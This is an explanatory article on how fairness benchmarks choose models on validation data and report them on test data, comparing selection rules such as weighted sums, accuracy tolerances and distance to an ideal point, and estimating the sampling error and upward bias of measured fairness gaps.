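# Selecting models on validation data and testing them on held-out data in fairness benchmarks, and why selected models can miss the test Pareto frontier

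## What does a fairness benchmark measure, and why does it split its data?

A fairness benchmark is a standard experiment for comparing methods that aim to reduce differences in how a machine-learning model treats groups of people. Researchers take datasets in which each row describes one person and train models on some of the rows. They then use rows that played no part in a model's training to measure how often its predictions are right and how much its errors differ between groups. A page introducing the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarking in general as one trick, which is to split the data, allow anything on the training part and rank the models on the test part.

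Fairness complicates data splitting in two ways. First, each model gets two scores, which often don't give a single ranking. Second, most methods have settings that must be chosen, so a benchmark trains many models, picks a few using a third portion of the data, and reports only those on the test portion. A model that looked unbeatable on the third portion can then do worse on both test scores than a model that wasn't picked.

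Most of this work uses tables of personal records. For example, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses US census survey data to predict income, employment, health insurance coverage, commuting time and changes of address, and compares errors across four racial groups.

### Error rates and fairness criteria

The models are binary classifiers, which predict yes or no, for instance whether a borrower will repay a loan. Usually the model first produces a score that is higher for people more likely to repay, and everyone who scores above a threshold gets a yes. Lowering the threshold admits more borrowers who would repay, but also more who would default. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a yes, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get a yes. Both can be calculated separately for each group.

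Demographic parity, a simple fairness criterion, holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to it from earlier work. A lender could satisfy it by approving well-qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another at the same rate. Even a perfect predictor of repayment violates it when repayment rates differ between groups.

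Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares people only with others who had the same outcome. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and S for the group. Equalized odds holds when, for every pair of groups g and h,

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = h, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and his co-authors also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

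Trained classifiers seldom meet equalized odds exactly, so a benchmark needs a measure of how far they miss. Cruz and Hardt use the largest gap in either rate between any two groups:

constraint violation = max over y, g and h of [ P(Ŷ = 1 | S = g, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = h, Y = y) ].

The constraint violation is the largest gap in true positive rate or false positive rate between any two groups, and a lower violation is fairer. An example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) has two groups with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the violation is 0.3. Four groups make six pairs and therefore twelve gaps, and the violation is still the largest of them.

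Other benchmarks measure fairness differently, so figures from different benchmarks are rarely comparable. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) studied the detection of fraudulent bank account applications, where a false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away. They divided the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest, so higher is fairer and 1 is perfect. None of these benchmarks settles whether error rates should be equal, a question that Cruz and Hardt expressly leave open.

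Fairness benchmarks also measure accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, because fairness alone is too easy to achieve. A classifier that rejects everyone has no gaps between groups. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) makes the same point about a classifier that decides at random, which is perfectly fair by almost any measure but useless.

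### Fairness interventions and their many versions

A fairness intervention is a method meant to reduce differences between groups. Researchers sort interventions by the stage at which they act. Preprocessing changes the data before training, for example by removing correlations between group membership and the other columns. Inprocessing changes the training, often by adding a penalty for unfairness. Postprocessing leaves the trained model as it is and changes its decisions, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group.

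Almost all of these methods have hyperparameters, settings that someone fixes before training begins. The number of trees in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) is one. The strength of a fairness penalty is another. According to Wei and Niethammer, many inprocessing methods choose the model parameters θ to minimise a sum of the form

error(θ) + λ × unfairness(θ),

where λ sets the exchange rate between the two. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the method gives up more accuracy for a given gain in fairness. No value of λ is the correct one, and so the intervention does not correspond to any one model. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the same pattern for debiasing methods in general: different strengths lead to different trade-offs.

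Settings that seem unrelated to fairness can also affect it. Cruz and colleagues count every decision in building a model as a hyperparameter, including the choice of algorithm and how the training rows are sampled. They trained 10,000 configurations of five standard algorithms on each of three datasets and found a wide spread of fairness at any given level of predictive performance. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports a similar spread for models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. But *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on artificial records generated under a privacy guarantee, tried 25 combinations of settings for each inprocessing method it tuned, and the trade-offs changed only slightly.

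A fair comparison should therefore try each intervention with a range of settings. A model trained with one hyperparameter setting is a candidate, and all the candidates from the same algorithm or intervention form a cohort. Cruz and Hardt compared 20 algorithms: four standard ones with no fairness intervention, and 16 pairings of a standard algorithm with a preprocessing or inprocessing method. They trained each with 50 randomly drawn settings, which makes 20 cohorts and 1,000 candidates per dataset. Searches on this scale can take a lot of computing. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers image models and tunes every method separately on every dataset, used more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

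### Training, validation and test data

Researchers have to choose which of a cohort's 50 candidates to report, so they split the data into three parts. They fit the models on the training set, compare the candidates and choose among them on the validation set, and measure the chosen ones on the test set. Cruz and Hardt gave 60% of the rows to training and 20% each to validation and testing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), which introduces a benchmarking tool for preprocessing methods, offers a split of 70%, 15% and 15% as an example.

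Results on the training set make a model look better than it is, because training fitted the model to those rows. Raschka states in the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2* that the error on a test sample is unbiased when the sample and the model were chosen independently. Validation rows meet this condition for each candidate model until someone uses them to choose among the candidates.

Suppose that 50 candidates would each classify exactly 80% of the population correctly. On a validation set of 1,000 people, chance will put some of them at 79% and others at 81% or more. The candidate with the highest score is selected, but its score is above 80% only by chance, and on new people it will average 80% again. The same happens with fairness, since the candidate with the smallest measured gap between groups probably owes part of its lead to the sample. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*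 (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore treats the validation error of a selected configuration as a biased estimate, and a separate held-out test set as the way to get an unbiased one.

Bias here means an average error over many possible samples, so selected models can still score better on a particular test set than on the validation set. In the bank fraud experiment, Cruz and colleagues compared seven procedures for tuning hyperparameters. For all seven, the selected models' average fairness was higher on test data than on validation data. For one procedure, it rose from 68.1% to 74.2%. Since every procedure used the same two datasets, the most likely explanation is that the test applicants were easier to treat evenly, which would raise every model's fairness and hide any selection bias.

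A separate test set corrects the estimate of the selected candidate's performance, but it doesn't change the selection, even if luck on the validation set put the wrong candidate first. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed large collections of single-objective tuning runs and found that in about 10% of cases the selected configuration was worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. A fairness benchmark has two objectives, so it needs a more careful definition of the wrong candidate.

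### Dominance and the three frontiers

Let acc(i) be the accuracy of candidate i and viol(i) its constraint violation. Candidate i dominates candidate j when

acc(i) ≥ acc(j) and viol(i) ≤ viol(j), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

Nobody who cares only about these two numbers has a reason to prefer j. The Pareto frontier of a set of candidates C consists of those that no other member dominates:

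frontier(C) = { i in C : no j in C dominates i }.

Of any two candidates on the frontier, one is more accurate and the other is fairer, so the choice between them depends on how much accuracy one would give up for fairness. The frontier also depends on which candidates are being compared. A model on the frontier of its own cohort may be far from the frontier of all 1,000 candidates in a benchmark, because a different algorithm produced better models.

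Three models with invented figures show how this works.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation violation | Test accuracy | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

On validation data, model 2 is more accurate and fairer than model 3, so it dominates model 3. Model 1 is the most accurate and the least fair, so it neither dominates the others nor is dominated. The validation frontier consists of models 1 and 2. On test data, model 3 is more accurate and fairer than model 2, so the test frontier consists of models 1 and 3. Someone who chose model 2 for its balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data would have to report a model that model 3 dominates on test data.

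The validation and test frontiers are both estimates of a third, the population frontier. Each candidate has a true accuracy and a true constraint violation, the values it would show over the whole population from which the rows came, and the population frontier is the frontier computed from those values. It is the one that matters to anybody who will use the model, but no one ever observes it. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study this gap in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They note that an exact frontier requires full knowledge of the distribution of the data, while a policymaker has only a finite sample. Their frontier covers every possible linear model and compares the groups' prediction errors in a regression problem, whereas a benchmark has a fixed list of trained classifiers, but the limitation is the same. In the invented example, the population frontier might contain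 model 2, model 3, or both, and we can't tell which from the table.

Published plots vary in which of the three they show. Cruz and colleagues plotted their selected fraud-detection models against the frontier on validation data. Wei and Niethammer evaluated their candidates on test data and kept only those that no other candidate dominated, which gives a test frontier.

This mismatch appeared in the benchmark by Cruz and Hardt. For an appendix figure on income prediction, they picked pairs of models, each pair from a single cohort. One model had the highest accuracy in the cohort, and the other had the highest weighted average of accuracy and fairness. They chose the models on validation data, where both lie on the frontier (ignoring ties in accuracy), because any model that dominated one of them would have scored higher and been chosen instead. They then plotted the models on test data.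 Their caption warns that some may not lie exactly on their cohort's frontier, because selection and reporting used different data. A model that no other in its cohort could beat on validation data can have a rival on test data that is at least as accurate, at least as fair, and better on one of the two. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) had already described this failure for hyperparameter tuning with any pair of objectives, and said that earlier literature had not discussed it.

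## Which rules pick a model from validation results, and do they change which intervention wins?

A selection rule picks one model from a set of candidates based on their validation results. Researchers use several rules and don't always report which. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a fairness benchmark for medical images, reviewed 17 earlier methods and benchmarks. Five specified no rule, and three reported a whole trade-off instead of one model. One reported the best test result for each metric, which amounts to selecting on the test set.

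Here, a is a candidate's accuracy and f is its fairness, both on validation data, with f scaled so that higher is fairer. If fairness is measured by constraint violation, f = 1 − violation. Three candidates with invented figures show how the rules differ.

| Candidate | a | f |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 |

No candidate dominates another, so all three are on the validation frontier.

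### Highest accuracy and the weighted sum

The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest a, here A, and ignores fairness. The weighted sum takes both into account by picking the candidate with the highest

o = αa + (1 − α)f,

where α is the weight on accuracy, between 0 and 1. Cruz and Hardt used both rules, and the formulas show why, ties in accuracy aside, no candidate could dominate their selected models on validation data.

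- **Weighted sum, with both weights positive.** If j dominated the selected model i, then a(j) ≥ a(i) and f(j) ≥ f(i), with one of them strict. That would make o(j) > o(i), so i would not have had the highest o.
- **Highest accuracy.** If j dominates the selected model i, then a(j) ≥ a(i). Since i has the highest accuracy, a(j) = a(i), and j can only be a fairer model of equal accuracy.

Breaking ties in accuracy by choosing the fairest candidate fixes the gap in the accuracy rule. Neither proof applies to test data, where all the values of a and f change.

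The weighted sum can't select every model on the frontier. Candidate B scores 0.74 at every α. Candidate A scores 0.60 + 0.30α, which is higher than 0.74 when α is above about 0.47, and C scores 0.90 − 0.30α, which is higher than 0.74 when α is below about 0.53. At least one of them therefore beats B at every α. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can select only models on the outward-bulging (convex) part of a frontier.

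Cruz and colleagues defend the weighted sum in their fraud-detection paper, arguing that varying α recovers the whole frontier when the problem is convex, and that the frontiers they observed were mostly convex. This is reasonable for the overall shape, but a benchmark's frontier is a finite set of points, and some can fall into small dents even when the general outline is convex. The weighted sum cannot select the models in those dents, which somebody might have preferred, though little is lost when the dents are shallow.

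The choice of fairness measure matters more. Suppose model X has an accuracy of 0.90 and false positive rates of 2% and 4% in two groups, while model Y has an accuracy of 0.87 and rates of 4% and 5%. If fairness is one minus the gap between the rates, X scores 0.98 and Y scores 0.99, and X has the higher equally weighted average, 0.94 to 0.93. If fairness is the lower rate divided by the higher, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.80, and Y has the higher average, 0.835 to 0.70. Both measures are in use, so specifying equal weights doesn't determine which model is picked unless the fairness measure is also specified.

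### Fairband: a weighted sum that sets its own weight

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, built the weighted sum o into a search method called Fairband. It trains many hyperparameter settings on a small slice of the training data, scores each by o on validation data, keeps about the best third, triples the training data for those and repeats. One round starts with 81 settings on about 1% of the training data and ends with a single setting on all of it. Other rounds start with fewer settings and more data. The weighted sum therefore determines which models get fully trained, as well as which one is finally selected.

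One version fixes α at 0.5. Another, FB-auto, recalculates it at each step from the average accuracy ā and average fairness f̄ of the current models:

α = 0.5 × (f̄ − ā) + 0.5.

If the models average 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on fairness, α is 0.3 and the search shifts towards fairness. Cruz and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that α increases linearly with f̄ − ā and must stay between 0 and 1. They call 0.5 the only feasible value for both constants, but a gentler slope would also keep α in range. Setting both to 0.5 also lets α take every value from 0 to 1.

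For the final choice, FB-auto recalculates α from all the settings it sampled, to adjust for the different ranges of the two metrics. The result therefore also depends on candidates that aren't selected. The mean accuracy of candidates A, B and C equals their mean fairness, so α is 0.5 and A ties with C. Adding a poor candidate with an accuracy of 0.30 and a fairness of 0.50 raises α to 0.525, and A wins. If the added candidate's two scores are swapped, C wins.

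The table shows the effect of the selection rule alone by comparing two versions of random search that differ only in how they choose the final model. One took the model with the best predictive performance, and the other used the weighted sum with α = 0.5. Results are test averages over 15 runs, in per cent. Performance is precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) on the first three datasets and recall (the true positive rate) on the fraud data.

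| Dataset | Best performance: performance | Best performance: fairness | Weighted sum: performance | Weighted sum: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School funding | 53.1 | 32.8 | 50.4 | 82.2 |
| Census income | 99.4 | 55.1 | 90.5 | 83.4 |
| Reoffending | 79.7 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 40.7 |
| Bank fraud | 67.4 | 40.4 | 63.8 | 66.6 |

Changing the rule raised test fairness on all four datasets and lowered performance by 3 to 9 points. FB-auto often did even better. Compared with Hyperband, the search method it extends, it improved test fairness by 93% on average and lowered performance by 7%.

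The validation results predicted some of these outcomes poorly. On the reoffending data, FB-auto's models averaged 97.0% fairness on validation data and 41.6% on test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to a strict limit on false positives, for which they set the threshold on validation data. On the income data, FB-auto had 90.6% precision and 95.6% fairness on validation data, and the version with fixed α had 91.9% and 94.2%, so both looked like reasonable compromises. On test data, FB-auto had 90.1% precision and 93.9% fairness, far ahead of the fixed-α version's 79.7% and 79.0%.

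A rule can also select mostly or only models without fairness interventions. When Cruz and colleagues added a well-known inprocessing method to the search on the income data, FB-auto still chose models from ordinary algorithms more than half the time. In their later fraud experiment, every model it selected came from LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

### Best fairness within an accuracy tolerance

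Another approach sets a limit on one metric and optimises the other. With a tolerance t, the rule is to

maximise f(i) among the candidates with a(i) ≥ a_max − t,

where a_max is the highest accuracy in the cohort. The reverse rule sets a minimum fairness and picks the most accurate candidate that meets it. This suits people who can say how much accuracy they would give up but can't put a price on each point of fairness.

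Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, selected models in two steps. They first found the highest accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into ten parts and uses each in turn for validation. They then shortlisted every setting with more than 90% of that accuracy (above 0.72 if the best is 0.80) and chose the one with the smallest gap in true positive rates.

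They did this to check whether tuning alone could achieve the same fairness as their own inprocessing method, and it couldn't. For a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier) without access to the group column, switching from highest accuracy to the two-step rule reduced the test gap from 0.10 to 0.09 on census income data and from 0.16 to 0.11 on German credit data, but left it at 0.25 on a dataset about drug use. Their own method, tuned with the same two-step rule, had gaps of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.10 on the same three datasets.

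These gains from selection are much smaller than those in the Fairband experiments, most likely because the candidates were less varied. Donini and colleagues varied one or two settings of a single algorithm, whereas Cruz and colleagues searched five algorithms and many settings for each, so their rule selected from models that differed far more in fairness.

On the data used for selection, a tolerance rule is nearly as safe as a weighted sum, because it never selects a dominated model if it breaks ties in fairness by accuracy. If model j dominates the selected model i, then j is at least as accurate as i and is also on the shortlist. Since i is the fairest model there, j can only match its fairness and must be more accurate, so the tie-break would have selected j instead. The rule can also select any model on the frontier, including those in dents, when the minimum accuracy is set to that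 model's accuracy. In the invented example, a minimum accuracy of 0.70 excludes C, and the rule selects B, the fairer of the other two.

The drawback is the sharp cutoff. A candidate that misses the limit by a thousandth is rejected, however fair it is, so a small measurement error near the limit can make the rule select a very different model.

### Smallest distance to an ideal point

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, a paper on fairness research in language processing, recommend measuring how far each model is from an ideal one. The distance to the optimum, or DTO, is

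DTO(i) = √[(a* − a(i))² + (f* − f(i))²],

where a* and f* are the accuracy and fairness of the ideal, or "utopia", point. The rule picks the candidate with the smallest DTO. With the ideal at (1, 1), A and C are each 0.41 away and B is 0.37 away, so B wins. Points at equal distance from the ideal form an arc, which can reach into a dent where a straight line can't.

If no candidate exceeds the ideal on either metric, none can dominate the selected model on the selection data. A dominating model would be at least as close to the ideal on both metrics and closer on one, so its DTO would be smaller.

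The location of the ideal point affects the result. Some researchers use (1, 1), and others combine the highest accuracy and the highest fairness that any candidate achieved. Suppose that a candidate falls short of the best observed accuracy by x and has a DTO of r. Raising the ideal accuracy by b, up to 1, changes the squared distance to

r² + 2bx + b².

The middle term grows with x, so if two candidates were tied before, the less accurate one is now further from the ideal point. An ideal of (1, 1) therefore favours accuracy whenever the best achievable accuracy is well below 1. Han and colleagues prove the same result in an appendix. They also advise normalising the two metrics if their scales differ, because DTO, like the weighted sum, depends on units.

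### Best performance for the worst-off group

All the rules so far treat fairness as equality between groups. A model can become more equal by getting worse for the group that was doing well, and Zong and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify in medical diagnosis. For such uses they prefer a rule that picks the model with the highest

min over g of U_g(i),

where U_g(i) is the model's performance for group g. They see equality as the better aim when a hospital is dividing up something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

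This rule can pick a model that has lower overall accuracy and a larger gap between groups. Suppose that one group makes up 90% of patients. Model i is right for 80% of this majority and 90% of the minority, while model j is right for 88% of the majority and 79% of the minority. Model j has the higher overall accuracy (87% against 81%) and the smaller gap (9 points against 10), but the rule picks model i because its accuracy on its worst group is higher (80% against 79%).

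MEDFAIR uses AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Its worst-group rule first drops any model if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. It then picks the remaining model with the highest AUC in its worst group. Zong and colleagues compared this rule with choosing the model with the highest overall performance, and with a form of DTO that measures distance to the best AUC achieved for each group. They applied all three rules to models trained without a fairness intervention, on 18 combinations of dataset and group attribute.

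The worst-group rule had an average rank of 1.49 for worst-group AUC, compared with 1.93 for DTO and 2.53 for the overall-performance rule. Its lead over the overall-performance rule was statistically significant. It ranked worse on overall AUC, but not significantly. For age groups in a set of lung scans, it raised worst-group AUC from 57.0 to 65.0 and lowered overall AUC by two points.

However, the worst-group rule, which is designed to maximise worst-group AUC, gave the best value in only 11 of the 18 cases. For age groups in a set of 384 eye scans, it gave a worst-group AUC of 91.4, while choosing by overall performance gave 98.3. On the validation data itself, the worst-group rule can't give a lower worst-group AUC than another rule choosing from the same models.

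MEDFAIR shows that the selection rule can change the results of a single training method. It doesn't show whether the rule changes which intervention performs best, because Zong and colleagues compared their 11 algorithms only under the worst-group rule. Under that rule, no intervention was significantly better than ordinary training.

### Four methods under seven rules

Han and colleagues tested whether the ranking of interventions depends on the selection rule. They used BIOS, a collection of about 396,000 online biographies, to predict which of 28 professions each person has. The four groups combine gender with whether the person comes from a wealthy country, and roughly 30% of the biographies have both labels. They used 65% of the data for training, 10% for development (validation) and 25% for testing.

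The fairness measure is based on how far each group's true positive rate is from the average for each profession. It combines the professions with a root mean square, which gives more weight to those with larger gaps.

They compared four debiasing methods. INLP takes a text's numerical representation and repeatedly removes the directions that reveal the group. ADV, DADV and A-ADV are adversarial methods, which train the classifier against a second model trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation.

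For each method, Han and colleagues used each of seven rules to pick a model on development data, then measured its DTO on test data, with the ideal at (1, 1). The table gives DTO multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The last two columns name the method with the lowest DTO on each split. Limits in the first column are in percentage points relative to a model with no debiasing.

| Rule applied to development data | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best on test | Best on development |
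|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP | ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV | DADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV | ADV |
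| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV | A-ADV |

Each method has the best test score under at least one rule, so a researcher who wanted a particular method to win could choose a defensible rule that favors it. Han and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule can bias any comparison of methods.

Some of these wins mean less than others. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four methods had test accuracies between 81.3% and 81.5%, close to the 82% of a model with no debiasing. INLP won because its most accurate version happened to be slightly fairer than the others. Under the highest-fairness rule, INLP's model had 100% fairness but only 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so this model probably labelled almost everyone a professor. DADV won under this rule largely because its rivals' accuracy collapsed.

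ADV won only once, by 0.7 points. For the adversarial methods, the accuracies and fairness scores behind that row have standard deviations of up to about 7 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The last two columns show that the winner also depends on the data split, with different methods winning on development and test data under four of the seven rules. When models were selected for highest accuracy, INLP was last on development data but first on test data. When they were selected for highest fairness with a 10-point accuracy tolerance, A-ADV fell from first to last. INLP had no wins on development data, so its one test win depends on the split as well as the rule.

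A fair objection is that the experiment always scores models by DTO but usually selects them by something else. Anyone who cares about DTO would select by it, and A-ADV then wins on both splits. But researchers who select by highest accuracy and then report a trade-off mix criteria in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the winner can depend on the selection rule, but weak evidence about how often it does, because it covers only one dataset and four methods, three of them closely related.

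### Comparing whole curves instead

Han and colleagues avoid picking a single model. For each method, they take the Pareto frontier over all settings of its trade-off hyperparameter and measure the area under it, with accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other. A larger area is better. The measure is closely related to hypervolume.

The area also has a connection with DTO. If θ is the angle at which one looks from the ideal point towards the curve, the area between the two is

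½ ∫ DTO(θ)² dθ, for θ from 0 to π/2,

and a smaller area here means a larger area under the frontier. (Han and colleagues write the integral without the half and the square, which would not give an area.) Moving the ideal point from the best observed accuracy up to 1 adds the same amount for every method, so the ranking stays the same. They also define a partial area, which covers only the part of the curve with, for example, acceptable accuracy.

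On BIOS, DADV had an area of 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better than A-ADV overall, whereas ranking by smallest DTO puts A-ADV ahead. They give no standard deviations for the areas, and DADV's half-point lead may disappear in a rerun.

They don't state which split the curve comes from. It was probably the test set, because they give the curve's highest accuracy as 0.82, and the most accurate selected models reached 81.5% on test data but only 80.7% on development data. If so, the approach still involves selection, because the test results determine which models are on the frontier. A model that was lucky on the test set adds to its method's area, while an unlucky one drops off the frontier and barely lowers the area. Adding candidates can never reduce the area, so a method with more settings has more chances to gain from luck.

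Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, avoided this problem. They trained fair classifiers on the outputs of large language models, kept only the classifiers on the validation frontier, and calculated an area from their test results. This area counts only accuracy above that of a classifier that gives everyone the most common answer. They scaled it so that 1 means perfect accuracy and fairness, and anything below 0 is worse than that classifier.

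Xian and colleagues also noticed that a method could get a large area through high accuracy alone. The curve extends sideways from the method's most accurate model across all higher levels of violation, which adds to the area even if the method performs badly where violations are low. They therefore changed the measure to give the low-violation region more weight.

DTO has also remained in use, but with different ideal points. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for fair classification, used (1, 1) to decide which stage of training to keep. To choose hyperparameters, it used the highest accuracy and highest fairness seen in training, even if they came from different algorithms. This second kind of ideal point changes whenever a new candidate exceeds the highest accuracy or fairness so far, so DTO scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used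 the same point.

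## How precisely can a data split measure accuracy and fairness?

In the comparison by Han and colleagues, several methods ranked differently on development and test data. Some changes in rank are unavoidable because every score comes from a sample of people. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. It is usually several times larger for a fairness gap than for accuracy, because the gap depends on far fewer people.

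### Standard errors

Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of a. Each row counts as 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and such a variable has a variance of a(1 − a). Accuracy is the average over n independent rows, which divides the variance by n, so

SE(accuracy) = √[a(1 − a) / n].

A true positive rate is also an average, but only over a group's positive cases, the people whose true outcome is yes. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true rates in two groups with n₁ and n₂ positive cases. The groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

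SE(gap) = √[t₁(1 − t₁) / n₁ + t₂(1 − t₂) / n₂].

Unless the rates are very different, the group with the fewest positive cases contributes most of this sum.

Take a validation set of 2,000 people, of whom 10% belong to a minority. If 30% of each group are positive cases, the majority has 540 and the minority has 60. Let the model have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, which makes its accuracy 0.8. Then

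SE(accuracy) = √(0.16 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009,

SE(gap) = √(0.16 / 60 + 0.16 / 540) ≈ 0.054.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or roughly 2 percentage points for accuracy and 11 for the gap. The 60 minority positives account for 90% of the gap's variance. Doubling the majority would lower the gap's standard error only to 0.053, while adding 200 minority members would lower it to 0.040. A split with the same composition would need about 74,000 people to measure the gap as precisely as this one measures accuracy.

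Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. In their simulation, the minority group made up 20% of the data, 20% of each group were positive cases, and the groups' true positive rates were 95% and 90%. They needed at least 96,000 labelled rows for a 95% chance of measuring the gap between these rates to within one percentage point. The formula gives about 98,000 if the minority has the lower rate. The six test sets in their experiments, all standard or similar to standard ones, had between 40 and 13,730 rows.

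The formula also works fairly well for very small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, includes a group of 42 people of unknown gender. The published rates imply that 18 of them were positive cases, with a true positive rate of 0.667. The formula gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.88, and the study's own interval, from resampling, was 0.44 to 0.88.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, proved the general result that, in large samples, the measured gap in positive decision rates is approximately normally distributed around the true gap. The same argument covers true positive rates. They recommend the normal approximation only when each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions. The worked example is too small to meet that rule, since the model would reject only about 12 of the 60 minority positives.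 Its standard error still holds, but its 95% interval is rough. For smaller counts, they use a Bayesian method that starts from a flat prior over the possible rates and updates it with the observed counts.

They also calculated when a group is too small to show any violation. If a model gives a negative decision to 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before even giving all of them a negative decision is statistically significant at the 5% level.

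Benchmarks show the same instability. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) ran ten-fold cross-validation with 10,000 different divisions of the German credit data. The gap in true positive rates between age groups varied more than accuracy did. Ferrara and colleagues split COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, into training and test sets in 20 random ways. For one small group, defined by a combination of attributes, the gap in positive decision rates exceeded 0.1, their threshold for flagging, in about half the splits. They retrained the model on every split, so some of this variation came from training.

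### Why measured gaps are usually too large

The standard error describes a signed gap, which is positive when one chosen group has the higher rate and negative when the other does. If the true gap is zero, the errors in both directions cancel on average. But the constraint violation ignores the sign, so errors in either direction make the model look less fair. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is

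√(2/π) × SE ≈ 0.80 × 0.054 ≈ 0.043.

A perfectly fair model in the example would therefore have an average measured gap of about 4 points.

The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, because chance then rarely reverses the sign. With the same standard error, a true gap of 0.05 is measured as 0.061 on average, and a true gap of 0.10 as 0.101. Because the bias is largest for small gaps, the fairest models are hard to tell apart. The average measured gaps of two models with true gaps of 0 and 0.05 differ by less than 0.02.

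Taking the larger of two gaps adds to the bias. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates. In the example, the gap between these rates has a standard error of 0.036, mostly because the minority has only 140 negative cases. If both true gaps are zero, the larger measured gap averages about 0.052.

The bias grows with the number of groups because the largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of several noisy rates. The table divides the 600 positive cases into equal groups that all have a true positive rate of 0.8. The last column shows the average largest gap under the normal approximation.

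| Groups | Positive cases per group | Average largest gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.159 |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. They proved that several of the measures overestimate this variation on average. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, all six were too high, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore seem less fair by language than by age simply because the data contain more languages than age bands.

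They offer a correction for one of the measures, the variance of performance across groups. On average,

measured variance = true variance + mean of the groups' squared standard errors,

so subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. The largest gap has no such simple correction.

Resampling doesn't remove the bias either. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a sample of the same size, with replacement, from the observed people and recalculating the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. But each group's measured rate already includes sampling error, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true performance and calculated 1,000 such intervals for the variance between groups. None contained the true value of zero, even with the simple correction applied to every resample. When they also corrected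 for the error that resampling adds, over 99% did. When the groups differed in true performance and were equal in size, 15% of intervals contained the true value with no correction, 68% with the first and 95% with both.

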